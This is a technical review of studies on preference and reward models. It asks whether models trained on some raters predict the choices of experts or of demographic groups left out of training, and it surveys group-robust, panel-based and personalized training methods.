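Most of the studies here score existing models on expert judgments, without controlling who rated the models' training data. A direct test would train a preference model on lay raters and score it on the judgments of physicians, lawyers, programmers or other professionals, or do the reverse, but none of the studies does this.

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study. The researchers asked scientists to rate AI-generated hypotheses based on the scientists' own papers, and 5,259 gave usable ratings. They turned the ratings into pairs and tested three leading general preference models on 5,000 of the pairs. They also trained models on other ratings from the survey. In the table, the range in the first row covers the three general models, and the ranges in the other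 two rows cover four scientific fields.

| Preference model | Feasibility | Probability of being true | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| General models | 50–53% | 51–55% | 47–51% |
| Trained on all three kinds of rating | 57–66% | 64–68% | 62–63% |
| Trained only on novelty ratings | 41–49% | 44–53% | 62–66% |

Training on scientists' ratings clearly helped, but the last row suggests that much of the benefit came from learning the specific question the scientists were asked. A model trained on scientists' ratings of novelty did worse than chance at predicting which hypotheses scientists thought feasible. General preference models are trained to predict which response people like better overall, so they could fail on these questions even if scientists had rated all their training data.

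Bao and colleagues also trained separate models for biology, chemistry, medicine and social science, but tested each only on its own field. A full leave-one-group-out test would remove one field at a time from the combined model's training data. Even that test would not separate differences in judgment from differences in subject matter, because biologists rated hypotheses about biology.

*Beyond Correctness* (2025) studies taste using 1,800 pairs of creative texts scored by 11 trained annotators. The pairs exclude texts with obvious factual or grammatical errors. Four conventional preference models averaged 52.7% accuracy, though two of them have identical results in every English genre, which looks like a copying error. Three models that write out their reasoning before choosing scored between 57% and 82% on the English pairs. The best of them predicted the annotators' taste well without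 being trained on their choices, so a lack of expert raters in the training data can't fully explain why the conventional models failed. Lay people didn't rate the same pairs, so it isn't clear that the models would have predicted lay taste any better.

*Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025) compared two sets of training data. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer2, a general dataset, scored 81.7% on pairs of responses to people seeking counseling. Adding counseling pairs to its training data raised the score to 97.5%. But GPT-4o had labeled the counseling pairs, following principles that experts helped write. Two therapists checked 200 of them and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% and 85%. The final model matched GPT-4o more closely than either therapist did, which suggests that it had partly learned GPT-4o's own labeling patterns. If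 the model's errors were unrelated to the therapists' disagreements with GPT-4o, the gain of 15.8 points would shrink to about 12 when measured against a therapist's choices.

AI judges also have trouble matching experts. *Med-RewardBench* (2025) found only moderate agreement between models and clinicians. In *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026), Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 judged sections of academic papers and chose the AI-written version over the expert one in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases. Scoring rubrics tuned on expert-written sections reversed this preference. Tuning the rubrics this way assumes that the expert text is better, but the writers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's study often preferred AI passages to human ones. It would be worth asking researchers to judge the sections to test that assumption.

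### The test that MultiPref would allow

MultiPref's data could be used to test this directly, but existing studies combine its expert and non-expert raters. *ResponseRank* (2025) trained preference models on one randomly chosen judgment per pair and scored them against the majority judgment of all the raters. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues report that Skywork, an existing preference model, was 65.1% accurate on MultiPref, but they give no separate figure for experts.

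To separate them, researchers could set aside a fifth of the prompts, a fifth of the experts and a fifth of the crowdworkers. They would train two models on the remaining pairs, one using a crowdworker's choice on each pair and the other using an expert's. Each model would predict what the held-out experts and crowdworkers chose on the held-out prompts. One round would provide roughly 840 expert judgments, and rotating the prompts and raters would provide more. The confidence intervals would have to account for clustering, because only 227 people rated the whole dataset.

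The results might look like this (the numbers are invented).

| Trained on | Accuracy on new crowdworkers | Accuracy on new experts |
|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 68% | 62% |
| Experts | 65% | 63% |

Both models do worse on the experts, perhaps only because experts disagree more with one another. Over both test groups, as with Lerner's classifiers, the models average 65.5% when the training and test raters are of the same kind and 63.5% when they aren't, so matching them adds 2 points.

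MultiPref's raters also recorded which response they considered more truthful. If training on the experts' labels helps mainly on pairs where the experts saw a difference in truthfulness, the crowdworkers' labels probably contain factual errors. If it helps just as much on pairs that both groups rated equally truthful, the experts are more likely applying different standards.

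## Predicting an unseen group from a description or a few ratings

A conditioned model receives information about the rater, so it may be able to adjust to a group missing from its training data, unlike an ordinary preference model. Papers that test such models often report accuracy on "unseen users", but use the phrase for three different conditions.

| What the model receives about the new group | Example | What high accuracy would mean |
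|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Only a prompt and two responses | The training raters' preferences carry over |
| A description | "Aged 65 or over, living in Mexico" | The model has learned how preferences vary with such descriptions |
| Some of its ratings | 20 choices by members of the group | A few choices are enough to place a new group among familiar tastes |

When a model receives some of a group's ratings, the group is only partly held out, and what the test measures depends on who supplied those ratings. If the model adapts to each person using that person's own earlier choices, the test measures personalization. To find out whether the model has learned about the group, researchers should adapt it with some members' choices and test it on other members' choices.

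Descriptions and ratings both need a control. Replacing a group's description with a randomly chosen one, as Cao and colleagues did with country names, shows whether the description's content matters. The equivalent control for ratings is to adapt the model with the same number of ratings from people outside the group.

### Descriptions that worked as name tags

The most thorough test of descriptions is *Beyond Demographics*, in which Orlikowski and colleagues combined five datasets with 147,297 ratings from 2,614 Americans. The raters judged the intimacy or sentiment of tweets, the offensiveness of Reddit comments, the politeness of emails, or the safety of chatbot conversations. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B to predict each person's rating, using the kind of output layer that preference models have. One version received only the text. The others also received the rater's age, gender,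 race and education, an arbitrary number identifying the rater, or both. The researchers trained each version with 30 random seeds.

When the test used new texts but familiar raters, the demographic attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. The identifying number improved them much more, and adding the attributes to it made little further difference. When the test raters were new, the attributes brought only negligible gains over the text alone. The number didn't help either, as one would expect, since these raters' numbers weren't in the training data.

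The likely explanation is that rare combinations of attributes identified individual raters. The intimacy dataset contains one Pacific Islander man aged 45 to 49 with at most a high school education. The average rater in that dataset supplied about 34 training ratings, enough for a model to learn that this description goes with, say, low scores. That pattern comes from one man, so it isn't reliable evidence about Pacific Islanders in general. By contrast, 16 white women aged 18 to 24 with college degrees share the same description, so the model can only use it to learn what they have in common.

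Orlikowski and colleagues checked this by comparing raters whose combination of attributes was unique with raters whose combination was common. Including the attributes helped most for the first group and brought no consistent improvement for the second. Another possible explanation they mention is that people with rare profiles may have had more distinctive experiences, which shape their judgments more strongly. But a model has the most data to learn a real demographic pattern from when many raters share a description, and in that case it learned almost nothing useful.

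The study held out individuals rather than groups, so the training data still included other raters of the same age, race or education. Predicting a wholly absent group should be harder. But the test could have missed a modest benefit. The number of new raters ranged from 25 for safety to 297 for sentiment, and the reported confidence intervals reflect differences between training runs, not the choice of test raters. Scoring individual ratings also hides shifts in a group's average. The raters judged single texts, so the result may not apply exactly to choices between two responses.

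### Predicting the answers of a group instead of a person

Descriptions look more useful for predicting a group's average. In *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) introduced SubPOP, a collection of American survey results, and fine-tuned language models to predict what share of a group would choose each answer, given the question and a label such as "lives in the South". The training data covered 22 groups and 3,229 questions from Pew Research Center polls. The researchers then tested the models on OpinionQA, whose questions come from other Pew polls.

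The study measured the distance between the predicted and actual answers, and compared it with the distance that sampling error alone would produce. Fine-tuning Llama-2-7B closed an average of 46.7% of the gap between the original model's distance and the sampling-error distance for the 22 groups in the training data, and 43.1% for 23 groups whose labels were not in the training data. So the loss from using a new label was small on average, though it varied.

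| Group with a new label | Related labels in the training data | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | Conservative, moderate, liberal | 55.5% |
| Aged 65 or over | None | 44% |
| Income of $30,000 to $50,000 | Under $30,000; $100,000 or more | 40.0% |
| Roman Catholic | Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist | 37.1% |
| Orthodox Christian | Protestant, Jewish, Hindu, Muslim, atheist | 29.8% |
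| Race recorded as "Other" | Black, White, Asian, Hispanic | 27.5% |

These groups were unseen only as labels. No training example described people aged 65 or over, but their answers counted towards the training averages for women, men, Democrats and Protestants. Men and women together made up 98.9% of the respondents in one of the polls, so almost everyone's answers were included. Several of the new labels are also next to or between labels used in training, as "very conservative" is. Pew releases individual answers, so researchers could run a stricter test by removing everyone aged 65 or over before calculating the training averages.

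The size of the improvement doesn't show how much the label contributed, because fine-tuning also teaches a model how Americans in general answer polls. Suh and colleagues therefore compared the model's predictions for one group with the real answers of other groups. The fine-tuned model's predictions for one education level were closer to the answers of people with a similar level than to those of people with a very different level. Real groups' answers show the same pattern, but the original model's predictions did not. Only two of the six education levels were in the training data, so the model had learned something about the order of the levels. It didn't reproduce the real pattern for the "Other" race category, which the researchers attribute to the mixture of people in it.

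SubPOP and *Beyond Demographics* can both be right, because a description helps more in predicting group averages than in predicting individuals, as Wang and colleagues found with judgments of offensiveness. The two papers' questions also differ. OpinionQA was built from questions on which American groups disagree, such as those about gun ownership, while ratings of an email's politeness differ less clearly by demographic group. Choices between two chatbot answers probably fall in between, and they will be closer to the survey questions when the answers differ in values.

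### When the description is very detailed

A fuller description could state what people value instead of leaving the model to infer it from their age. Ghate, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested in *EVALUESTEER* whether preference models can use such a profile. They took 18 sets of values from respondents to the World Values Survey and combined each with 16 sets of style preferences, such as a taste for short, warm answers. GPT-4o wrote pairs of responses that differed in the values they expressed, in style, or in both. Two conventional preference models and four language models acting as judges then had to choose the response that fitted the profile.

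With no profile, the best model chose correctly 42% of the time. With the complete profile of about 200 statements on values and four on style, it reached about 75%. When the profile contained only the statements relevant to the question, accuracy exceeded 99%. That figure is high partly because the researchers had kept only conversations on which GPT-4.1 chose correctly with the relevant statements. The 25-point difference between the complete profile and the relevant statements therefore measures how well a model finds the useful part of a long profile. The models tested were from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may be better at this.

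When one response matched the user's values and the other matched the user's preferred style, all six models chose the style match more often. They still did so when the researchers cut the profile to four statements of each kind. A preference model given a description of devout users who like warm answers might therefore prefer a warm secular answer to a colder religious one.

Ghate and colleagues derived the correct choice between responses from each profile rather than collecting choices from real people. They assumed that people always prefer the response closer to their stated values, and they describe this artificial setting as an upper bound on performance. A demographic label contains much less information than a profile of 200 statements, so a model that receives only the label has to infer most of what the profile states.

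### How a model adapts to a few ratings

A model can estimate a new group's tastes directly from some of the group's choices. Training a separate preference model on 20 choices rarely works, because a model with billions of parameters can fit 20 choices in many ways. Most methods therefore use a large dataset to learn what raters have in common, and use the new group's choices to estimate only a few numbers.

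*Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* expresses this as

r(x, y) = w · φ(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, y is the response, and φ is a list of features of the response, such as its detail or warmth. The weights w measure how much a particular rater likes or dislikes each feature. The model learns the features from all the training raters and then keeps them fixed. To adapt to a new rater, it estimates only w.

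Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and the average training rater has weights of 1 and 1. A new rater makes 20 choices. In ten of them, one response is a unit more detailed and equally warm, and the rater picks it twice. In the other ten, one response is a unit warmer and equally detailed, and the rater picks it eight times. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the best-fitting weights are

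w(detail) = ln(2/8) = −1.39  
w(warmth) = ln(8/2) = 1.39

In a new pair, response A is two units more detailed and one unit warmer than B. With the average weights, A leads by 2 + 1 = 3, so the model predicts a 95% chance that the rater prefers A. With the fitted weights, A's lead is 2 × (−1.39) + 1.39 = −1.39, and the chance falls to 20%.

Ten choices don't quite establish that this rater dislikes detail, because the standard error of each weight is 0.79 and the 95% interval for the weight on detail runs from −2.9 to 0.2. With 40 choices in the same proportion, the interval would run from −2.2 to −0.6. For a group, the choices could come from many members, and the fitted weights would describe their average taste.

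The model's features limit what it can learn from a held-out group's ratings, however many there are. Suppose the features measure only detail and warmth. If two responses are equally detailed and equally warm but only one mentions God, the model gives each a 50% chance of being preferred, whatever the weights are. The features are learned from the training raters' choices, so if none of those raters cared about religious content, the features probably won't capture it. A few ratings may therefore be enough to predict a held-out group that combines familiar tastes in a new way, but even a large number may help little if the group cares about something the training raters didn't.

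The features must also come from data that identifies the raters. In one comparison, researchers took an ordinary preference model, trained on everyone's choices without rater identities, and refitted only its last layer to each new rater. It did no better than the original model. The lack of reliable rater identifiers in many public datasets therefore hinders adaptation too.

*PAL* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) restricts the weights more tightly. The model learns a small number of typical raters, called prototypes, and treats everyone else as a mixture of them. In one version, each person's reward is a weighted average of the prototypes' rewards, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A new person therefore has to give fewer ratings, but the restriction rules out some tastes. If every prototype likes detail, no mixture of them can dislike it, so the model couldn't represent the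 rater in the example.

An earlier method learns to adapt to new groups instead of fitting weights. In *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) added a small network to a language model and trained it on survey answers from many groups. At each training step, the network received some of a group's answers and predicted the rest. Given 15 or 20 answered questions from a new group, the network predicted the group's other answers without further training.

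### Results by number of ratings

The published results are encouraging, but most of the "raters" in them are artificial.

| Method | New raters or groups | Ratings supplied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAL | Simulated raters who prefer long or short summaries | 10 | 91.6% accuracy, compared with 92.8% for training raters |
| Reward features | 500 simulated raters with 13 likes or dislikes | 10 | About 70% accuracy |
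| Reward features | The same kind of simulated raters | 30 | Good adaptation, with only slight gains from more ratings |
| Reward features | Existing preference models acting as raters | 50 | Equal to or better than models without rater-specific features in most cases |
| Group Preference Optimization | Held-out American groups and countries | 15 or 20 | 7.1% and 8.4% above the next-best method |

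PAL's result comes from a dataset of Reddit summaries in which simulated choices based on length replaced the original raters' choices. Most simulated raters preferred the longer summary, and the rest preferred the shorter one. The model had two prototypes, so adapting to a new rater mostly meant working out which length that rater preferred, and one or two consistent choices would be enough for that. With real people who differ in more than one way, ten choices would reveal much less about a rater's preferences.

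PAL's lead over its main competitor, P-DPO, also mixes two of the conditions distinguished at the start. P-DPO scored 91.0% on training raters but only 55.3% on new ones, 36 points below PAL. It normally treats everyone it doesn't recognize as the same generic user, and its score on new raters was almost identical to that of a model with no personalization. The 36-point gap therefore seems to compare PAL given ten ratings with P-DPO given none. Chen and colleagues report that PAL beat the baselines on new raters with as few as two ratings, which is consistent with the task being simple.

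The simulated raters in the reward-features study were more varied. Each rater liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 different raters. The model had to learn the properties from the raters' choices. With ten examples in their prompts, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro predicted the new raters' choices no better than chance. These are old models, and a liking for adverbs is an unusual preference to infer from ten examples, so the comparison is weak evidence about how well current language models infer ordinary human tastes.

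The same study includes a leave-one-out test that uses public preference models as raters instead of people, eight in one dataset and ten in another. The researchers held out each model in turn, trained on the others' choices, and adapted to the held-out model with 50 examples. They kept only the pairs on which at least three models disagreed with the majority, which makes differences between raters easier to detect. Rater-specific features matched or beat the alternatives in most cases.

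The researchers argue that each of these models reflects a group's opinions, and that real individuals would differ more and so benefit more from adaptation. That is plausible, but people, unlike preference models, also contradict themselves. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, suggest that people's consistency probably doesn't exceed 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect. They also took the five people who had made the most choices in the original version of the Reddit data and found that a majority vote of the five matched each person's choices 81% to 87% of the time. For these people, even perfect adaptation could therefore add at most 13 to 19 percentage points to the accuracy of a perfect model of the majority.

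Group Preference Optimization used real people's answers and held out whole groups, so it comes closest to a leave-one-group-out test. The researchers trained on 40%, 60% or 80% of the groups and tested on the rest. The 22 American groups overlap, as in SubPOP, so a held-out group such as Republicans shared members with training groups such as men. The gain was similar for the 14 countries, which don't overlap. In the example of Nigeria, fewer than ten answered questions were enough to improve the predictions. However, the training and test groups had answered the same survey questions, so the network may have learned from other countries how people tend to answer the test questions.

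Zhao and colleagues also trained a separate reward model for each group on the same 15 or 20 answers. These reward models did worse than fine-tuning the language model on those answers, perhaps because they overfitted. Dong and colleagues likewise found, in a comparison of eight personalization methods, that methods that train the model to adapt worked better for new users. In the same comparison, personalization reduced scores on safety and reasoning tests by up to 20%. A study of adaptation to a new group should therefore check that the model still rejects harmful or incorrect answers.

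### The number of raters in the training data

Before a model can adapt to anyone, it needs training data from enough different people. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* derives a limit on how far a model's average error in training can be from its average error on the whole population. For m raters who each judge n pairs, the difference is at most

[g + √(g² + 18gm(V_within/n + V_between))] / 3m

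with probability at least 1 − δ, where g = ln(2/δ). The error on each choice is a capped version of log loss, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. V_within is how much the error varies from one pair to another for the same person, and V_between is how much the average error varies from person to person.

Increasing n, the number of pairs per rater, reduces only V_within, so extra judgments from the same people soon stop helping, as in a test set. The limit falls toward zero as m grows. The next table uses invented variances of 0.04 within raters and 0.01 between them, with δ = 0.05.

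| Raters | Pairs per rater | Total judgments | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100 | 4,000 | 0.084 |
| 40 | Unlimited | Unlimited | 0.084 |
| 400 | 10 | 4,000 | 0.019 |
| 4,000 | 1 | 4,000 | 0.010 |

Under the formula, the best use of a fixed budget is to recruit as many raters as possible and collect one judgment from each. But a conditioned model can't learn much about a rater's weights from a single choice, and the researchers acknowledge that one judgment per rater may not be feasible. The formula applies to a model fixed in advance. A second version, for a model that training has selected from many candidates, has a higher limit but depends on the two variances and the number of raters in a similar way.

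The proof assumes that the raters are a random sample of the people the model will serve. If the sample of 4,000 raters includes no Brazilians, the bound guarantees a small difference only for the population that was sampled, not for Brazilians. The bound is a reason to recruit more raters, but it can't replace testing the model on a group that recruitment missed.

### What real people gain from a model adapted to them

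*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on people whose earlier choices some of the models had learned from. The researchers invited participants in the PRISM dataset to return after two years, and 530 people from 52 countries did. Each talked with four models at once without knowing which was which. The first was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was a copy fine-tuned on the pooled preferences of all PRISM participants. The third was fine-tuned on the same preferences, but with a separate learned representation of each person. The fourth was a Llama model without this fine-tuning, with a written description of the participant in its prompt.

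| Model | Chosen as the best opening response | Rating compared with the ordinary model (100-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Individually adapted | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Pooled preferences | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary | 22.0% | 0 |
| Description in the prompt | 17.7% | −3.6 |

Pooled preferences account for about three quarters of the improvement in ratings. The individually adapted model had a further advantage of 1.5 points, which was statistically significant, but its lead in opening choices narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests. By the paper's estimates, it would win about 53% of direct comparisons with the pooled model. Old data probably doesn't explain the small benefit of individual adaptation, since 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down two years earlier still applied.

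Length accounts for some of these differences. The fine-tuned models wrote longer answers, and each additional 100 characters in an opening response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. After adjustment for length, the individually adapted model kept a significant advantage over the ordinary one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank more. The descriptions did poorly largely because they led to shorter answers, so this result is weak evidence that they were misleading.

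All the participants had contributed to the training data, so the study measures how much a person's own ratings add to a model already trained on everyone's, not how well a model serves a new group. It also compared chat models, so it doesn't give a preference model's accuracy. To test a held-out group, the researchers could train another pooled model without the participants from one country, then ask those participants to compare it with the original.

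*PRISM-X* also tested whether a description is enough to predict a person's choice. Kirk and colleagues gave GPT-4o each participant's demographics, values and stated preferences, and asked it to rank the four conversations as that person would. It identified the person's favorite 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A perfect score was not realistic, because the participants' own ratings and rankings of the same conversations agreed on a favorite only 68.8% of the time. Both GPT-4o and the participants tended to rank longer and more specific answers higher, which would raise GPT-4o's score even if it ignored the descriptions. Giving GPT-4o another participant's description would show how much of the 15 points above chance came from using the right person's description.

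## Changing who is in the training pool and how they are weighted

A conditioned model needs information about each rater whenever someone uses it. Developers who want one set of scores for everyone must instead change whose ratings the model learns from or how much each rating counts. Researchers have tried several versions of both. None of the studies below left a group out of training and then measured how well the model predicted that group's choices, though one did part of this.

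### Drawing a representative panel

*Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* borrows a method from citizens' assemblies, whose organizers choose members by lottery subject to quotas. The researchers set quotas so that a panel of PRISM participants would match US adults on age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment and marital status, with each group's share within a tenth of its target. The largest panel that could meet the quotas had 145 members. Many panels of that size met them, so the researchers chose one by lottery, setting the odds to give the rater least likely to be selected as high a chance as possible.

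The researchers used this lottery to train two models. The Hard Panel model learned only from the members of one panel, while the Soft Panel model learned from everyone, with each rater weighted by their chance of selection. The two training objectives are identical when averaged over all the panels the lottery could draw. Both models were versions of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, trained by direct preference optimization. GPT-5.2 then ranked the models' answers to 3,000 questions by how well they followed 75 principles, which about 1,000 Americans had proposed and voted on in an earlier project.

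| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average passes through the data | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 1 |
| PRISM's own US sample | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2 |
| Soft Panel | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 3 |
| All of PRISM, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 4 |
| None (original model) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The Hard Panel model's answer ranked above that of the model trained on all of PRISM 61.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the Soft Panel model's answer. The researchers credit the panel's representativeness, but the Soft Panel has the same objective on average, so by that explanation it should have done about as well. The number of passes through the data could explain the ranking instead. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so models with less data trained on each pair more often, and those models ranked higher. The ranking held when the researchers retrained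 the top two models for fewer steps, until their parameters had changed about as much as the others', but the Hard Panel model had still trained on each pair about 12 times. Training on 145 randomly chosen participants for the same number of steps would show how much the quotas contribute.

Only 56 of the 145 panel members were in the US, because the quotas did not cover country. The panel's model still ranked above the one trained on PRISM's American sample 57.6% of the time, which is another reason to doubt that a closer match to American opinion explains the result.

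A lottery can choose only among the people in the pool. If PRISM had no participants over 65, no panel could meet the age quota, and the algorithm would at least reveal the problem. Where a group is present but small, weighting it up has a cost. Suppose group D makes up 10% of an AI system's users but only 10 of its 1,000 raters. Giving each of the ten 11 times the weight of anyone else raises D's share to 10%. The effective number of raters, by the usual formula, is

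(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights) = 1,100² / 2,200 = 550

So the developer loses almost half of the sample's statistical value, and D's influence still depends on the tastes of ten people. If D has no raters, weighting cannot give it any influence.

### Training on one group at a time

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, did exclude groups from training. They recruited 1,095 people in the US and Germany to rate responses to gender-related prompts on toxicity, emotional awareness and three other qualities. They then fine-tuned seven language models separately on the ratings of women and men, liberals and conservatives, and White and Black participants, with equal numbers of ratings from the two groups in each comparison.

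Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 4.9 percentage points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives', and models trained on White participants' ratings scored 4.6 points higher than those trained on Black participants'. Training on women's ratings instead of men's reduced toxicity by 3.5 points. The groups whose ratings produced the higher scores had also judged the original responses more strictly. For example, liberal and White participants had found them less emotionally aware than conservative and Black participants had.

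This is half of a leave-one-group-out test, because the women's models were fine-tuned without men's ratings, but men didn't rate those models' outputs. GPT-4o-mini scored all the outputs instead. Its scores agreed with human experts' 85% of the time, but the scores reflect its own standard. If that standard is closer to liberals' than to conservatives', the liberal models will score higher even if each group prefers the model trained on its own ratings. Asking both groups to compare both models' answers would show which model each group prefers.

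The study also compared ways of handling disagreement. Each response had about three raters, and they disagreed about 85% of the time.

| Ratings used in training | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| All of them | −0.242 |
| The average for each response | −0.229 |
| The majority's rating | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | −0.146 |
| Only responses on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement is useful information and that models should learn from all of it. Majority voting does suppress minority views. If 20% of raters hold the opposite view to everyone else, they supply 20% of the individual ratings but form the majority in only about 10% of randomly drawn panels of three and 6% of panels of five.

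The table supports keeping disagreement less strongly than it appears to. Averaging also reduces the ratings of each response to one number, yet it did nearly as well as keeping them all. Perhaps the benefit comes from giving every rating some influence. The last row also reflects a shortage of data, because requiring full agreement leaves only about 260 of the 1,761 responses. The study didn't measure whether predictions improved for a minority, and lower toxicity doesn't show that they did.

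### An equal vote for each group

Another way to stop a large group from dominating is to train one model per group and combine the models' predictions by majority vote. Lerner and colleagues did this with their nine classifiers of fairness judgments, which they had trained separately on women, men, White raters, non-White raters, two age groups and three political groups. They compared this ensemble with the single classifier trained on everyone's labels.

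The ensemble was significantly more accurate for eight of the nine groups, with raters under 38 as the exception. Lerner and colleagues also divided the raters into 24 intersections of gender, race, age and politics. The ensemble did significantly better on nine of them, and the single classifier on none. The largest gain, from 44.7% to 54.8%, was for non-White Republican women aged 38 and over, but that group had only five raters.

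The gains may not come from giving small groups equal weight. White raters were already about 61% of the pool, and they gained more than any other group (5.4 points). Women and men, who didn't need extra weight, gained about 4 points each. Combining several models usually improves accuracy because their errors partly cancel, whichever raters they were trained on. Training nine classifiers on random groups of the same sizes would show how much of the gain comes from combining models.

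All the tested groups were also in the training data, and the labels were guesses about the average American's opinion. To hold out non-White raters, one would have to drop the non-White classifier from the vote and also remove those raters' labels from the training data for the gender, age and political classifiers. Non-White women, for example, also helped train the women's classifier.

Such an ensemble is also difficult to use in RLHF, because the algorithm needs a score for each response and a majority vote may not correspond to any set of scores. If three models rank three responses A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Averaging the models' scores avoids such cycles but gives more influence to models with a wider range of scores, so developers would first have to put the scores on a common scale.

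### Equal scores for each group's answers

Li and colleagues, whose audit found that preference models agree more with some groups than with others, also proposed a repair called FaRM (fair reward modeling). They used the answers to controversial questions that GPT-4o had written in the persona of each demographic group. FaRM fine-tunes a finished preference model to give two groups' answers to the same question equal scores, without letting the model change too much:

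loss = (1 − λ) × (r(A₁) − r(A₂))² + λ × (distance from the original parameters)²

A₁ and A₂ are the two groups' answers, and λ sets the balance between the aims. The researchers applied this to two preference models. Averaged over nine attributes, the gap in agreement between PRISM's highest and lowest groups fell from 5.9 to 3.4 points for the first model and from 5.5 to 3.1 for the second. Scores on a general test of preference models also fell, by an average of 4.6 points for the first and 8.6 for the second.

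As Li and colleagues note, a model that gives every response the same score would satisfy the first part of the formula perfectly. Moving partway toward such a model also reduces the spread. Suppose a model agrees with one group 70% of the time and with another 62%. If it loses half of its advantage over guessing, the figures fall to 60% and 56%, which halves the gap but leaves both groups worse off. Li and colleagues report that agreement improved for groups the models had served badly and fell slightly for some others, so lost accuracy doesn't fully explain the smaller spread. But they tried several values of λ and reported the model that did best on the test data, and the spread is a noisy measure when one group has three members.

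On distinctive pairs, FaRM's penalty also pushes the model toward equal scores for a Christian's and a Muslim's answer, which means predicting a 50% chance that any rater prefers the Christian's answer. Most Christians and most Muslims will not be indifferent, so the model doesn't predict either group's preferences on these pairs. The penalty may still be a fair way to train a chatbot that serves both groups.

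Li and colleagues divided their data by question, so every group's persona appeared in training. They could test for generalization by, for example, leaving out all the answers written as a Muslim and checking whether agreement with PRISM's Muslim participants still improves.

### Minimizing the largest group loss

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss over all choices, so it can leave a small group with a large loss. Group-robust training minimizes the loss of whichever group has the largest:

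minimize over models: max(L₁, L₂, …, L_K)

L₁ to L_K are the average losses on the K groups in the training data. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) applied this idea to direct preference optimization. Its algorithm repeatedly multiplies each group's weight by a factor that grows with the group's loss. In a simplified version, two groups start with equal weights and have losses of 0.55 and 0.60. If each step multiplies a group's weight by e^loss and the losses stay the same, the second group's share of the total weight is 51% after one step and 73% after 20. In practice, the second group's loss falls as its weight rises, and the weights settle.

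The method does little to help a model that gives each response the same score for every rater when two groups have opposite preferences, as in the earlier example, where 80% of raters always prefer response A and 20% always prefer B.

| Training minimizes | A's lead over B | Loss on the 80% | Loss on the 20% | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The average loss | 1.39 | 0.22 | 1.61 | 0.50 |
| The largest group loss | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

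The second model protects the minority by making no predictions. Ramesh and colleagues avoid this by adding the group's name or number to the prompt, which makes their model a conditioned one. But a new group's label will not have appeared in the training data.

The researchers tested the method on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, treating each country's most popular answer as the preferred response. Compared with ordinary training, the method improved results for the worst-served country and narrowed the gap between countries. All five countries were in the training data, so the experiment did not test generalization to held-out countries. The researchers acknowledge that the method has no significant advantage when groups are equal in size and difficulty, and that it can reduce average performance.

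A group may also have a large loss because its members disagree with one another. If they split 60 to 40 on every pair, no model that ignores who the rater is can get the loss below 0.67, and the algorithm will keep adding weight to the group even when its loss can't fall any further. Measuring each group's loss relative to that of a model trained only on that group would reduce the problem.

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) apply the same principle one stage later. They train several preference models, assign each rater to the model that best predicts that rater's choices, retrain each model on its assigned raters' choices, and repeat. They then train the language model to raise the score of whichever group is currently worst off. The method needs no demographic information.

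To show why it might be necessary, the researchers trained a single preference model on two groups of simulated raters in different proportions.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy on the majority | Accuracy on the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2 to 1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6 to 1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10 to 1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs as soon as one group outnumbers the other. A minority that makes up a third of the raters fares almost as badly as one that makes up about a tenth.

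There is only modest evidence that the method fixes this. In three experiments, the MaxMin model's answers beat the original language model's 55.6% to 60.0% of the time for the group that became the minority in the unbalanced datasets. The figure was 45.0% to 46.0% for models trained on a 10 to 1 mixture. But the MaxMin models learned from equal numbers of both groups, and ordinary training on equal numbers reached 52.0% to 54.0%. With 50 test prompts, each of these percentages has a standard error of about 7 points. GPT-4 simulated all the raters and judged the results. The test raters were new, but they belonged to the same two groups as the training raters.

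### What the guarantee covers

Suppose group-robust training ends with losses of 0.55 on group A and 0.60 on group B. In a population where a share w comes from A and the rest from B, the expected loss is

0.55w + 0.60(1 − w)

This is never more than 0.60, whatever w is. If a product launches in a country with a different mixture of A and B, the developer knows the worst possible result, apart from sampling error. Ramesh and colleagues point out that minimizing the largest group loss is equivalent to minimizing the loss on the worst possible mixture of the training groups.

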